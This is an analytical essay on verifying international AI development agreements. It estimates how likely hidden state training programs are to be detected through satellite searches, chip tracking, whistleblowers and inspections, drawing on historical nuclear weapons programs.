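How large a hidden facility must be depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 chip on a large training job performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a facility with 10,000 of them would pass the superintelligence treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. It would need about eight years to reach 10^27, the level above which MacAskill's draft for a joint lab requires permission. A facility with 100,000 chips would reach that level in nine or ten months.

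Hidden programs are therefore easier to find under a joint lab that lets members train smaller models openly than under a treaty that bans nearly all large training, because breaking the lab's main rule quickly enough to be useful takes a big facility. But the advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because a member can do a lot with an existing model by training it further or running many copies, and this takes fewer chips than building a new one.

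### Looking for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, chiefly by satellite. Smaller ones are harder to find because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and there are far more of them to check. The paper cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 100 kilowatts.

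The 10-megawatt line is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single open-source classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. These misses show that small facilities can escape this program, but not where the limit lies for an intelligence agency with better images and other sources. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge both points.

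Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. One analysis suggests that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but it cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, and it describes this part of its findings as very uncertain. Failing to rule out such facilities is compatible with almost any chance of detecting them, since even inspectors who would find nine in ten could not rule out a hidden one.

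### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. A search for a single huge building could miss the program, because several modest data centers may be able to share one training run. Very few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialized memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

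Researchers have used public data to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. China accounts for about 1.1 million of the rest, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden programs of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. A separate public effort, which looked only for large sites, located the sites holding 15 percent of the chips.

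Other estimates are more optimistic. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would still leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips untracked. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

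Export controls are a practical test of how well chips can be tracked, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of them. A hidden program using 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 2 percent of the smuggled total.

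Epoch AI had to assume what share of chip smuggling is detected. Its central estimate is about 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The low end of its range is 10 percent, and the high end is 60 percent in one part of the report and 80 percent in another. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also uncover earlier shipments, so some of this detection comes long after the chips have arrived, when it would be less useful to the partners of a joint AI lab than to a prosecutor.

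Larger losses can happen further up the supply chain. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. American officials have since tightened the rules for chip factories, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) still finds gaps in checks on intermediaries.

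A joint lab could do better than this because its members would include the chip-making countries and agree to register their chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if every new chip went into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Any chips that stayed hidden would then lose value as newer ones replaced them. But if Epoch AI's estimate is right, smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips past export controls, so the hidden stock could be large.

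### People who might talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff who agree to interviews, and national intelligence agencies. A state that evades one layer might still be caught by another.

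Only the human layers could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of open problems. They say it is unclear how well the human layers would work, since that depends partly on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If each of the three human layers had a 25 percent chance of exposing a program, and the three were fully independent, their combined chance would be 58 percent. In practice it would be lower, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting can probably keep them quiet in interviews too.

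Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines 28 ways of checking compliance and reaches a similar view. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against them. He also thinks AI research is harder to detect than the weapons programs intelligence agencies searched for in the past, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centers.

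His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sounds more confident in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which concludes that an operation spread over many sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI is promoting a treaty that depends on this being true, so its warning about secret data centers probably deserves more weight than its reassurance about distributed operations.

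Many people work on or supply a data center, and Scher and colleagues mention researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. They expect willing whistleblowers because governments would sign their treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. Whistleblowers might be less common with a joint lab, since states could join one to save money. An engineer who sees the hidden program as a harmless national project also has less reason to report it.

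### When the suspect is a member of the lab

Members of a joint AI lab would be harder to catch than outsiders in some ways and easier in others. They would be harder to catch partly because their staff would come home knowing the lab's methods. Scher suggests keeping algorithms secret to slow covert projects, because outsiders would then have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Former lab staff would not face that delay. They could also skip much of the experimental work, though that work is hard to detect anyway. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which he considers effectively undetectable.

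But the partners would know exactly who had learned these methods. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier development, and the joint lab's former staff would be a small part of that group. If several dozen of them went home and dropped out of professional life, intelligence agencies would have a good place to start looking.

Members would also own chips for legitimate reasons, so their partners might know about every data center in the country and still miss a forbidden training run inside one. Scher and Thiergart think that if a state wanted to mislead inspectors, they would struggle to tell what its chips were doing from outside measurements such as power consumption, although temporary access to the code would help. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites because inspectors with continuous access can insist on switching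 off any chips whose use they can't verify. A joint lab would need that authority in its founding agreement, and members may not want to grant it over computers also used for military or commercial work.

Nuclear inspectors have had much more success at sites they knew about. Baker notes that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared facilities. He found no state that had attempted to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the standard safeguards, although Iraq at least planned to in its crash program of 1990. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities elsewhere. Good inspections of a joint lab's declared data centers might likewise push cheating into undeclared ones.

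After Iraq, agreements called Additional Protocols gave inspectors broader powers. Baker found no major failure under these agreements, but he describes them as nearly untested against secret weapons work. The inspectors still depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Scher adds that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but none has ever done so. Members of a joint lab might be just as reluctant to accuse a partner whose chips and money they need.

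### More efficient training and fewer informants

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the requirement fell tenfold, a facility with 10,000 chips could do in nine or ten months what now takes one with 100,000 chips the same time. That would take a little over three years if the requirement halved each year, or about two if it fell by two-thirds each year. Both rates are illustrations. Koopmanschap and Barten don't forecast a rate, but they expect falling requirements to undermine the search for hidden facilities before they undermine other kinds of enforcement.

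Small programs may benefit less from efficiency gains than this suggests. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations work differently at small and large scales, and developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments work less well in larger ones. A hidden program would have to test its ideas on more chips or accept the risk that they fail. The joint lab would also benefit from every efficiency gain it knew about, so the hidden program could reach a given level of capability with less computing power and still not catch up with the lab.

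Anyone can download and run open-weight models. If these models stay within several months of the frontier, as Scher's figure for open-source knowledge would suggest, a member could also start a hidden program from one of them instead of training its own. Open models would tend to fall further behind if the joint lab included all the leading developers and kept its models private.

Automated research could weaken verification that relies on people. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project will need computing power but few human experts. If each person who knows about a program had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. These numbers are arbitrary, and a large data center would still need builders and technicians, but a small loyal team would clearly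 be much less likely to be exposed than a large one.

Automation could also make monitoring easier in some respects. Scher points out that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of researchers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important as AI floods the world with disinformation and noise. It also warns that AI may help counterintelligence services predict where foreign officers will operate. That could make human sources harder to recruit.

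Chip tracking works against these trends, and the supply chain it depends on is unlikely to disperse in the next few years. Over time, partners should get better at finding a given number of hidden chips, but those chips will be able to do more. A joint lab would benefit from starting its count early, because it wouldn't have to search later for chips it had registered before the efficiency gains arrived.

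### How long earlier programs stayed hidden

The hidden programs described earlier lasted a long time. The dates below are approximate because governments often suspected something years before they had firm evidence.

| Program | Start | Firm outside evidence | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, nuclear | 1971 | 1975 | 4 | American review of its purchases |
| Brazil, nuclear | 1978 | 1986 | 8 | Journalists |
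| Russia, 9M729 missile | 2005 | 2013 | 8 | American intelligence |
| Taiwan, nuclear (first effort) | 1967 | 1976 | 9 | American scrutiny |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Inspections after a war |
| Iran, nuclear | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Exiled opposition group |
| Soviet Union, biological | 1971 | 1989 | 18 | Defector |

Routine inspections exposed none of these seven programs, unlike North Korea's, where inspectors caught discrepancies in the plutonium accounts. The seven ran for a combined total of about 74 years before discovery, or roughly a 9 percent chance of exposure in any one year. At that rate, outsiders would find 18 percent of hidden programs within two years and 26 percent within three.

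This rate could be too high for AI because it leaves out programs that nobody ever found. Adding Soviet whaling, which stayed secret for about 45 years, would lower it to under 7 percent. The rate could also be too low, because a large AI program needs a lot of electricity and depends on chips from a handful of factories. South Korea's program was found the fastest, and South Korea is the case most like a member of a joint lab, because it bought its equipment from countries that were already watching it.

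Inspectors would have less time to find a hidden AI program than a hidden nuclear one. Iraq worked for a decade without getting a bomb, whereas in Gan's model a country needs only 12 months to catch up with a rival that has stopped. The IAEA inspects declared nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. A joint lab would need a similar schedule, with shorter intervals as training became more efficient.

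### What secrecy does to the program

A hidden program would be much smaller than its open rivals. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, and says the American developer xAI had a comparable stock at the end of 2025. A hidden program with 100,000 would have about 15 percent as many as xAI, and one with 10,000 about 1.5 percent. A joint lab might be several times larger than xAI. Rodriguez and Cox report that in Plan A, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

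The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in its scenario less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. Because this estimate combines two conditions, the chance that inspectors would find the project could be lower than 90 percent. For example, a project with a 40 percent chance of staying hidden and a 20 percent chance of being fast enough would succeed only 8 percent of the time. One reader objected that China might gain from such a deal even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. The same motive may have kept Russia in the INF Treaty while it developed its missile.

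How much a hidden program is worth compared with an open one therefore depends on what the member wants. If it hopes to match the joint lab, a hidden program probably provides less than 30 percent of the value. If it wants a model that no partner can switch off, even a weaker one, the figure could be 70 percent or more. Both figures are guesses. Using the model widely would also risk exposing the program, since partners might notice abilities that the member's declared work couldn't explain.

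Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the original price was about $25,000 a chip, and Epoch AI says chips can resell for one and a half to two times the original price. For 100,000 chips, that would add between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion to the original price. This premium is a lot for most governments but far less than the $21 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading cluster's hardware in 2028. A member that could misuse lawfully bought chips would avoid it. The delays, the extra security and the difficulty of recruiting people who can't be told what they will work on may be greater obstacles.

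### Estimates by size

The ranges below are judgments, since nobody has measured these probabilities. They assume that a member of a joint lab runs a hidden program for two years, and that the lab registers chips, inspects declared sites and has help from capable intelligence agencies. The last column also assumes that AI systems do most of the research, which leaves fewer people who could reveal the program.

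| Hidden program (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Chance of discovery in two years | With automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | More than 80 years | 5–15% | 3–10% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 8 to 80 years | 10–30% | 5–20% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 months to 8 years | 30–60% | 20–50% |
| Over 100,000 | Less than 10 months | 60–90% | 50–85% |

The historical rate of 18 percent over two years falls in the second row, where buildings are hard to recognize and most of the evidence would have to come from people. The third row is higher because satellites, purchase records and a larger workforce add to the chance of discovery. It goes no higher than 60 percent because no published work shows how well these methods perform against a state trying to defeat them. Without registration and inspections, the estimates in all four rows should be lower, perhaps by half in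 the middle two.

These ranges would deter the largest programs, given the model's thresholds of 20 and 43 percent. Programs of 10,000 to 100,000 are the main problem because their range includes the higher threshold, so a member that mainly wants independence might reasonably take the risk. Smaller programs would often escape detection, but for now they are too small to train a frontier model from scratch.

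Partners would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. According to War on the Rocks, the number of inspections each side proposed in the 1963 nuclear test ban talks was a political judgment rather than a technical finding. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. A joint lab could make a similar compromise by allowing national programs that are too small for its inspectors to detect reliably, then lowering the size limit as detection improves. More efficient training would make that compromise riskier each year, because the permitted programs would become more capable even without adding chips.
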